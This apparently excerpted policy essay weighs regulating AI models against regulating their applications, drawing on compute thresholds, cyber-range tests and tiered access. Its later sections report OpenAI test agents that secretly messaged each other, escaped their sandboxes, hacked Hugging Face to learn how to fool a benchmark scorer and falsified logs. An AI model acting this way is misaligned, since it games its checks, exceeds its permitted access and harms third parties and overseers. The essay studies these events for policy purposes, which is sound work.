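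Emission limits come closer to covering a component with many uses. The same small engine can power a pump or a generator and produces much the same fumes in either, so it makes sense to fix the problem at the engine factory. The AI equivalent would be a fault that appears in almost every product built on a model. Ng's Senate statement lists the internal combustion engine next to AI as a general-purpose technology. That example is awkward for his argument, because governments have regulated the engine directly for decades.

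All these rules deal with the effects of using the component normally, unlike the controls on motor drives. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it extremely fast, and its motor needs alternating current at a much higher frequency than the 50 or 60 hertz of the mains. A frequency changer can supply that current. American export rules, which follow a list agreed by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, cover frequency changers that can run at 600 hertz or more, deliver at least 40 volt-amperes and hold the frequency to within 0.2%. Exporters need a licence to send them to many countries, even if the buyer says they are for machine tools.

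The rules also exempt a device that the manufacturer has locked below these limits, if the buyer can unlock it only with the manufacturer's help or with special software or codes that are themselves controlled. Such a lock is much like a safeguard on a hosted model. Whether the rules cover a device therefore depends on what the customer can make it do.

These export rules are therefore a precedent for regulating motor equipment by its capabilities, before anyone has misused it, to prevent someone from building a weapon. The precedent is limited because the rules don't restrict domestic sales. They also work alongside a rule based on use, which requires American exporters to get a licence for almost any item, however ordinary, if they know it will help someone make nuclear weapons.

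The law treats frequency changers very differently from hammers, even though both have many legitimate uses. One reason is that frequency changers can help make nuclear weapons, which can do so much damage that governments don't want to wait and punish whoever uses them. A court can deal with somebody who attacks a neighbour with a hammer. The other reason is that a technical test can distinguish the frequency changers that matter from most factory equipment, but no such test can identify dangerous hammers.

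Ng's computer manufacturer is in a similar position. The United States has long controlled exports of very powerful computers, partly because of their military uses, but it doesn't expect the manufacturer to prevent every bank hack. (What a component maker owes to people injured by a finished product is a separate matter of liability law.)

A model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon would resemble the frequency changer in the scale of possible harm. But a test as clear as the 600-hertz threshold is harder to find for models, because skill in virology helps vaccine researchers as well as attackers. A model also has thousands of other abilities that a regulator has no reason to restrict. The motor-drive precedent therefore supports a duty to check for a few grave dangers much better than it supports general control over models. A legislature still has to decide which models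 to check, and size is one possible criterion.

### Are large models like high-horsepower motors?

Ng objected to measuring models by computation. He compared it to horsepower, arguing that a 2-horsepower motor and a 100-horsepower one can both power machinery in a bioweapons lab. But several of his examples for AI are tasks that need little ability. A weak model can give bad medical advice, perhaps more easily than a strong one, but it can't find a new flaw in well-defended software.

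Horsepower limits are also less silly than Ng suggests. American pilots need extra training before they can command an aeroplane with an engine of more than 200 horsepower. Some planes just above the line are surely easier to fly than some below it, but the rule is simple to apply and roughly right.

A *compute threshold* is meant to work in a similar way. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, American bills often set a high one. For a typical language model, developers can estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

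C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each *token*, or word fragment, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 500 billion such parameters, trained on 30 trillion tokens, would need about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, slightly below the 10²⁶ threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. To reach 10²⁶ in about three months, a developer would need around 30,000 chips, if each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses 40% of that capacity for useful work. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, this would cost about $140 million.

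Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended such thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argued that training compute correlates with capability and risk, that developers can estimate it before training begins, and that outsiders can check it. They considered it an imperfect measure and wanted it used as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, not to decide what precautions a developer must take. With such a filter, nobody would have to test a small start-up's model for bioweapons knowledge if the model is clearly too weak to have any.

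Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, was much more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Better data and training methods let small models outperform larger ones, and techniques applied after the main training run can make a model much more capable with little extra computation. She wanted any thresholds that governments do use to change as the field does and to include other measures of risk.

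Hooker's criticism looks stronger now than it did in 2024. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. That figure includes the reinforcement learning after the main training run, according to a clarification mentioned in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more.

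California's law counts the computing operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training. On its face, a model that advanced the frontier with fewer than 10²⁶ operations in total isn't a "frontier model" in California. Anthropic probably still has a frontier developer's duties because of its largest models. But a company that built only models below that threshold might have none of those duties, however capable its models were.

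### How quickly does a threshold go out of date?

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. This means that developers need about a sixth as much computation to reach the same level of capability as they did a year before. If the rate stays constant, the computation needed after *t* years is:

C(t) = 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

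A capability that took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two years. On the same assumptions about chips and prices, the cost would fall from $140 million to about $23 million and then $4 million. By then a well-funded start-up could train a model as capable as the ones the law was written for, using less than 3% of the computation that triggers it.

This may be too pessimistic for small developers. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help large training runs a lot and small ones very little. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with public methods and data from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, they found that better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models improved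 it 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than twofold a year. At that rate, training that took 10²⁶ operations would still take about 2.8 × 10²⁵ after two years, ten times as many as at the sixfold rate.

But their runs were ten million times smaller than 10²⁶ operations and left out the leading labs' secrets and everything after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. The sixfold figure could even be too low. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high, and anyone who relies on inflated estimates for recent models will underestimate how efficient they are. I don't put much weight on the exact rate. A fixed threshold will miss more models over time at either rate, though the rate affects whether legislators have a year or several before it matters.

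Lowering the threshold has drawbacks too. In October 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised a draft federal bill that would cover models above 10²⁵ operations, saying it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He later put the leading models at around 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the proposed line, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported. Kaplan's disclosure a few days later suggests that this figure is a poor guide to the whole frontier. Sacks still has a point about the future, because more companies with unremarkable models will cross any fixed line as computing gets cheaper. The lower line would also soon be outdated. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, a capability that once needed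 10²⁶ operations would need fewer than 10²⁵ after about 15 months.

Horsepower measures what a motor can do, and 100 horsepower today is the same as it was a century ago. Training computation measures what went into making a model, so it is more like the weight of copper in a motor. The closer equivalent of horsepower is the model's capability.

Some researchers are looking for a better measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that labs compare models by their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any further training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a member of the testing organisation METR who thought this much better than computation alone, because it captures gains in efficiency. Kaplan welcomed the idea but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss also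 leaves out whatever a model learns from reinforcement learning, and it doesn't directly measure whether the model can help with a weapon.

Ng was right that computation is a flawed measure of risk, and his case is stronger now than it was in 2023. But this isn't enough for premise 3 to count against developer rules in general. Capability may still be dangerous even if computation measures it poorly, and a legislature could use a low compute threshold to decide which developers must run a few inexpensive tests, then impose the costly duties only for models that do worryingly well on them.

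## Is safety a property of the model or of its use?

A law that requires developers to test their most capable models assumes that a tester can learn something about safety by examining a model on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that this assumption is mostly mistaken. Ng relied on their essay when he attacked SB 1047. It is probably the best defence of premise 1, that the benefits and harms of AI arise in its applications, though it is more qualified than Ng's version.

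### The phishing email

Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for a polite email about an urgent deadline that asks an accountant to open an attachment. If the attachment contains malicious software, the email is phishing. But the email itself looks like thousands that offices send every day. The harmful part is the attachment, and the criminal has no reason to show it to the model. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email is to make it refuse to write emails at all.

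The general argument goes roughly like this:

1. Whether an output does harm often depends on facts outside the conversation.
2. An attacker can withhold those facts, so a malicious request looks the same as an honest one.
3. The model must therefore help both people or refuse both.
4. For most tasks, refusing both would cost honest users too much.

Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, where attackers use its output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of known malicious links, which also catch phishing emails that people write themselves. This is a stronger argument than Ng's point about jailbreaks, because it would hold even if nobody could get round a model's safeguards, since a model that followed its safety training perfectly would still write the email.

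They applied the same reasoning to disinformation and biological weapons. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would mostly ask questions about ordinary laboratory work, so a model that was certain never to help would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. Like Ng, they also thought the information was easy to find and the practical work was the hard part.

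The essay allows some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful however they are used, so a model should refuse to make them. The essay originally put non-consensual intimate images in the same group, but this was corrected after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person in the picture has consented. The corrected essay still considers refusing to generate any nudes a reasonable policy, because it inconveniences honest users much less than refusing to write emails would.

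That correction, though made in a footnote, is important because it means a model's lack of context isn't enough to decide where a defence belongs. Someone also has to compare the harm from refusing honest requests with the harm from granting malicious ones, and the answer can differ between emails, nude images and virology.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor want from developers

Narayanan and Kapoor still thought developers should have some duties. They suggested requiring anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They argued that misuse is easier to spot afterwards than to prevent request by request, because an investigator can look at hundreds of queries from one account and may be able to connect them to an actual attack.

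They also wanted to keep red teaming but change its purpose. Asking whether someone can misuse a model is pointless, since the answer is always yes. Testers should instead find out what attackers can newly do with the best models, so that everyone else has time to prepare. They wanted early warning, for example, of a model that could automate a complex cyberattack from beginning to end.

They doubted that developers would look hard enough for dangers in their own models. A developer that builds the best possible hacking system around its model may discover a danger it can't fix, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway. They concluded that outsiders should lead the testing. Their reasoning is close to an argument for the independent scrutiny that some frontier AI bills require, although they didn't draw that conclusion and were wary of who funds the outsiders.

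*AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's later slides on a paper and book project with Kapoor, puts this in a broader theory of how technology spreads. It separates the invention of a method from the products that use it and from the slow process by which people and organisations adapt. Narayanan sees a "big gap between models and products" and points out that testing a model doesn't reveal whether a product built on it is useful. If that gap is wide, society has time to respond to dangers as they appear.

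The policy that follows is resilience, or making society better at withstanding and recovering from harm. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical summary by the blogger oliviahelens, reports that Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience their overall approach to catastrophic risk and warn that drastic measures against superintelligent AI would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. But a model may be able to cause harm before it can be turned into a useful product. A hospital has to fit a diagnosis assistant into its records, staff training and legal obligations, while a criminal needs something that works once and has no regulator to satisfy.

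### The case for acting upstream

The best-known reply, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), was published before the argument it answers. Several of its contributors worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Hooker, the critic of compute thresholds, also contributed, though being listed didn't imply agreement with every claim. The paper argued, for three reasons, that rules for particular sectors are valuable but will leave some of the most severe risks unaddressed.

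The first is that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's average error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly as developers add computation and data, but its ability at a specific task can jump. The paper's examples are harmless ones, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi, and it acknowledges a dispute about whether such jumps are real. Capabilities can also grow after release, when someone trains the model further, gives it tools or finds a better way to prompt it. Telling earlier models to reason step by step made them noticeably better at some problems.

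The second is that developers can't reliably make a released model safe. They may not know every danger to guard against, and attackers keep finding ways past the safeguards against known dangers.

Finally, capabilities spread. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one is far cheaper, so many more people can misuse a model than can make one. Other developers often matched a new result within a year or two, and theft or leaks can spread a model faster. When Meta gave researchers restricted access to the weights of its first LLaMA model in February 2023, copies were on public websites within a week.

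These reasons make it hard to rely on rules for hospitals, banks and power companies. A regulator can inspect a hospital, but it doesn't know in advance which criminals will use a new capability, and they won't apply for a licence. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted developers to assess risks before release, let outside experts examine their models, and repeat the assessment as new information appears. They also considered requiring licences to release frontier models, or even to develop them, which is much more than any of the three state laws requires.

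The first reason supports their case less than it appears to. If nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, or test it on every possible task, a developer can run all the required tests and still miss something. That is a reason both to repeat tests after release and to invest in the downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor prefer.

The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that how harmful a model's behavior is may depend almost entirely on "context that is not visible during model development". A later revision of *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) accepted all three problems they had raised, and also cited Narayanan and Kapoor for the point that harm is not merely a property of the model. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply from May 2024, claimed only that some safety measures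 work best on the model and others on the system or the setting around it. It objected to blanket statements that exclude either.

### "Is it safe?" and "Can it do this?"

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from confusing a model's safety with its capabilities. Nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who will use it, for what, and with which defences in place. But a tester can find out in a laboratory whether the model can break into a well-defended network, before it has any customers.

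The second question also depends partly on context. Testers have to choose the network, tools and budget, and these choices may change the answer. A success shows that the model has the capability under those conditions, but a failure is weaker evidence because a more skilled tester might have succeeded with the same model.

Developers already ask the second question about unreleased models. OpenAI's safety framework has a "Critical" level for cyber capability. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a broad goal. The definition mentions no application. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that its then-unreleased Astra model had reached this level.

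### Can models break into a company's network?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests this by building simulated company networks and letting models attack them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on one of them, a small and weakly defended network called The Last Ones. AISI reported that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and finished an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

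The institute then built a harder test network, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research and has separate corporate, management and research sections. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), a security company helped build it and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Unlike earlier test networks, it contained no deliberate weak path for models to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no account on the company's systems. The testers told them to gain control of the research section and gave them no further help.

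Two OpenAI models solved the cyber test Zero Energy in every run they completed. AISI announced the result on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and the run counts come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
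| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Twelve runs is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain the result, since a model that succeeded three times in four would succeed in all 12 only about 3% of the time. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also did original security research, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built tools.

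Several conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not get the same help. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system to notice the attack and respond. One of the usual Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest security updates. The network was small, with no real users and none of the cloud services most companies use. A setup error also gave the models more direct access to internal systems than AISI had intended.

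These are serious limits on the claim that the models could do the same to a real bank. They matter less for comparing models, because GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantages and failed every time. AISI did not test the newer models with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a skilled human in charge, so the test may also understate what those models can do.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, also found a large improvement. In this separate test, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of easy challenges, 15% of medium ones and 17% of hard ones, while GPT-6 Astra solved 63%, 30% and 39%. Neither model solved any challenge at the highest level, "Elite". Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels probably don't match what is difficult for a model.

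All this supports Anderljung and colleagues' first reason, in a slightly different form. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that models increasingly gain the ability to attack networks as a by-product of getting better at programming and working independently. A developer that only wants a model to program better may therefore also make it better at attacking networks, and no rule about the model's intended use would require anyone to check for that.

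The result also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to use testing as an early warning. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra between 10 and 13 November, before OpenAI released it. After AISI published the result, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess how well they could withstand an attack. That is a downstream defence, but it depended on someone testing the model first.

### Do models help novices in a laboratory?

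The evidence about biology is weaker, and the best controlled experiment supports the sceptics' view. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of real laboratory tasks of the kind that virologists perform. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet.

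Only 5.2% of people with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, and the researchers estimated from the pooled results that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6, so the data are consistent with anything from a small hindrance to a large benefit.

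The trial is good evidence for Ng's Olympic medal comparison, at least for novices using mid-2025 models, since reading correct instructions did not make people competent at lab work. It is much weaker evidence about late-2026 models or attackers who already have some training. Because so few people in either group finished, the trial could also have missed a moderate effect.

Anthropic reached a more worrying judgement about a newer model in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September. The company judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thought, with some uncertainty, that the model still could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. This is a company's judgement of its own model, not a controlled trial. Both findings can be true, since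 a person with technical training differs from a novice and the models are more than a year apart. Only another trial with current models would show how much of the difference between the findings is real.

### One model, two levels of access

Anthropic now sells the same model in two versions. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) introduced the arrangement in June. Anyone could use Fable, but a weaker model answered when a user asked about certain risky topics. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and at first only a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers could use it. The current versions work similarly. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published in November, Fable 5.2 is open to all and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply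 for Mythos 5.2.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that safety depends on more than the model. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model but plainly aren't equally safe, at least where a member of the public with bad intentions is concerned. But Anthropic made all the choices that separate the two versions, and it made them before any hospital or software company had built a product. It decided which topics to block, how cautious the filters should be and who could get past them.

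The arrangement fits badly into Ng's division between technology and applications. Fable is more than a trained model because it comes with filters and access rules, but it has no particular purpose, so it isn't an application in Ng's sense. Many of the safety decisions about a hosted model are about these filters and access rules, which a law on medical devices or lending software wouldn't cover. Suppose the company with the hospital diagnosis assistant built it on Fable. If the filters blocked a doctor's question about a poisoning, the company couldn't switch them off itself and would have to ask Anthropic.

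Anthropic has also changed which requests it blocks. The original filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes on harmless requests. In August the company cut biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). In September it kept a wide safety margin for cybersecurity, accepting that this would block some harmless requests.

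This partly answers the claim that a model must either help with all bioengineering or refuse it all. A developer can refuse requests in a narrower, riskier part of biology and let most scientists carry on. Virologists still lose useful help, and an attacker may still get some from the permitted questions. Outsiders would struggle to judge whether 85% was the right cut, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to block less and a reputational reason to block more.

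Checking who the customer is also gives the provider some of the context that the model lacks. A criminal and a consultant hired by a network's owner can use identical words to ask for help probing the network for weaknesses. The model can't see the consultant's contract, so the provider can ask for evidence of it. Similarly, OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts that it judges to be higher risk and monitors them across more of their conversations.

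Monitoring matters because models don't refuse every forbidden request. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider that notices the early attempts can close the account. All these measures require a provider between the user and the model, so they don't apply to open-weight models that people run themselves.

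### Which version of premise 1 survives?

The phishing argument was about models that write one email at a time. A model that carries out a whole attack has much more context, because it chooses which of the target's weak points to exploit, breaks in and takes control. The attacker can't hide the harmful part from a model that is doing it. The model still can't determine whether the network's owner has given permission, but a provider can sometimes check. An attacker could split the work into innocent-looking pieces, but would then have to plan and assemble the attack themselves, losing much of the benefit of an autonomous model.

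Premise 1 is therefore too strong if it means that nothing relevant to safety happens before someone builds an application. Capabilities arise in training, testers can measure some of them before release, and the provider's choices about safeguards and access change who can use them. (Harm during a developer's own experiments is a further problem for this version.)

The weaker claim that no test of a model alone can certify its safety still holds, because the same capability can help or harm depending on who uses it and what defences they meet. The Zero Energy result fits this well. A company could use GPT-6.2 Astra to find the holes in its own network, and a regulator that saw only the test score couldn't tell whether releasing the model would increase or reduce break-ins.

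Ng's later claim, that safety depends "much more" on the application than on the technology, is true of some harms and not others. The harm from fake reviews, biased lending and poor medical advice depends almost entirely on the product and the people using it; many models can write a review, for example. An attack on a hardened network depends mainly on the model's capability, which is scarce in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol lacked that capability, but its successors have it.

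The weaker premise is a good reason for legislators to write use rules and spend money on downstream defences. It counts against any law that treats passing a test as proof of safety, or failing one as enough reason for a ban, but not against requiring developers to test for a few grave capabilities, warn the people who need to prepare, and explain which safeguards they chose and why.

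## Can a model do harm before it has any application?

A model already has capabilities while a company is still testing it in its data centre, before it has any customers. In Ng's Senate statement, such a model counts as technology, so the law has nothing to regulate until somebody builds a product.

Developers use unreleased models for research and coding, and they train and test them on tasks that require a working computer. Some of these models never reach the public. Developers also switch off safeguards for some tests, since a filter that blocks hacking would hide how well the model can hack. A developer's own staff may therefore be running a stronger and less restrained model than any customer can buy.

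Rules for products don't apply before a model has an application. A medical regulator can inspect a hospital's diagnosis assistant once a company offers it for sale, but it has no reason to visit the lab that is training the model. Yet a model can do harm before then. In July 2026, agents running mainly on a model that OpenAI never intended to release broke into another company's systems.

### A hacking test with impossible tasks

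On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents through ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. Each agent had to exploit a known weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran without the usual cyber filters on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

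The agents worked in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant to keep them apart from one another. They could install software only through an internal service. But some tasks seem to have had no solution, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reported that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

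On 8 July an agent stuck on its task discovered that it could leave messages in the package service. Other agents replied, and eventually about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Agents also found previously unknown flaws in the service and used them to reach the internet, where they came across login credentials for Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

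Around 700 agents took part in the attack that followed, between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained administrator-level access to part of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. They also proposed a change to the company's private code, which never went into use. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the damage to customers was much more limited, and the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed to relate to hacking tests.

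### Who noticed?

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the company shut the agents out and reported the attack to law enforcement. It analysed the attack with an open-weight model because hosted models had refused to process the evidence. It didn't yet know whose agents had attacked it.

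OpenAI didn't know either, although it had seen several warnings. Its technical report gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left each other notes during training runs and reached the internet | An OpenAI team saw some of this, but the leaders who handled July's incident did not grasp its significance |
| 27 June | Set off an alert by scanning OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
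| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service, which they had already taken over | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the attack and cut off access |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was safe |
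| 19–21 July | Gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led OpenAI to link its agents to Hugging Face's attack, and it told the public a day later |

The alert on 19 July was about the agents' activity inside OpenAI, not the attack on Hugging Face. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to find out.

OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and looks for misbehaviour, but had not applied it to these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident, so the software might do worse against a new kind of misbehaviour, but only OpenAI could have applied it to these tests.

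### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its role, it wrote that the agents had been trying to obtain the test's solutions. But METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that the agents had mostly been trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The agents had little need for the solutions. Greenblatt (2026) recounts in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours they had found a way to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended weakness. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would contain clues about how to pass this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed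 without the attack.

"Motive" here means the reasons the models wrote down as they worked. METR had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases and in solutions or records of earlier attempts in 89. The categories overlap, so OpenAI's first account had some basis but was incomplete. In 21 cases, the reasons included helping other agents.

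These figures are approximate. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR warned that this model made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents whose records it was reading. But Hugging Face separately reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, so METR's report isn't the only evidence of the attack's scale.

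The motive matters for the law because rules on AI use mostly tell people what they may not do with AI, and here nobody asked for the attack or was trying to misuse the agents. Some agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, and a few refused to take part. But of the 533 that had been active on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

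Turning a model into a product can also make it safer, although people usually expect the danger to appear at that point. In an experiment after the incident, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and supporting software could make attacks on infrastructure more than 100 times rarer.

### Stolen weights

An unreleased model can also do harm if it is stolen. Whoever copies the weights can run the model without filters or monitoring, and the developer can't close the thief's account. The size of the files makes theft slower. A trillion parameters at one byte each fill about a terabyte, which would take around nine days to copy over a connection limited to 10 megabits a second. Anthropic described limits on outgoing data when it announced stricter security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the research model's weights into restricted storage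 and removed the other available copies. Product rules would not require these measures. Ng could answer that theft is already a crime and that developers have every commercial reason to prevent it. But a developer that weighs only its own losses will spend too little on security, because other people would suffer most of the damage from a cyberattack with the stolen model.

### Does existing law already apply?

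Opponents of developer rules can point out that breaking into computers is illegal whether or not anyone has released the software that does it. Schneier on Security asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law, and compared the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped. But a prosecution would be difficult because the law's main offences require intentional or knowing conduct, not just carelessness. Robert Morris, the student who wrote the worm, meant it to enter other people's computers, even if he didn't mean it to do so much damage. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had told the agents to attack only their assigned targets and had tried to keep them off the internet.

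Negligence fits better, because Hugging Face could argue that a reasonable company would have stopped the tests after the warnings in June and early July, or at least monitored them more closely. Hugging Face would also have to prove its losses, and American courts often limit claims for purely financial harm. California has separately sued OpenAI over the attack.

Anyone who replies this way concedes that a developer can be responsible for what its model does before anyone uses it. The reply also works only if the victim finds out whom to sue. Hugging Face learned that from OpenAI, a week after shutting the agents out. A less capable victim, or a less forthcoming developer, might never have made the connection. A duty to report incidents would therefore make existing law work better without creating any new liability for harm.

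Laws and bills on frontier AI treat internal use in different ways:

- SB 1047's duties before training would have covered internal models, but its later risk assessment exempted models used only for training and evaluation.
- California's SB 53 and, once they take effect, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round its developer's oversight.
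- The European Union's AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market.
- The SAFE AI Act, which three members of the US House outlined in November, is partly a response to models that "break out of test environments", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), though the announcement doesn't specify duties for internal use.

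SB 53 was in force in July, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. As passed, the law counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had falsified the record of their own actions. The falsifications it saw were small, obvious trials aimed at fooling the scorer, not people. Lawyers could argue either way about whether they were enough to meet that clause.

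### How much regulation does one break-in justify?

Nobody died, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers the public. The damage was far below the $1 billion in the state laws' definition of catastrophic risk. Requiring licences to train or release a model would be a large step to take in response. OpenAI also acted without a new law. It paused some training, isolated its sandboxes better and now requires monitoring for all tests in which models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

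This is a good argument against licensing, but it includes a concession that some response is necessary, and it gives little reason to reject lighter duties, such as monitoring tests and reporting escapes. The evidence is also stronger than the argument implies. Anthropic has reported similar escapes and METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. Most were presumably much less serious than this one.

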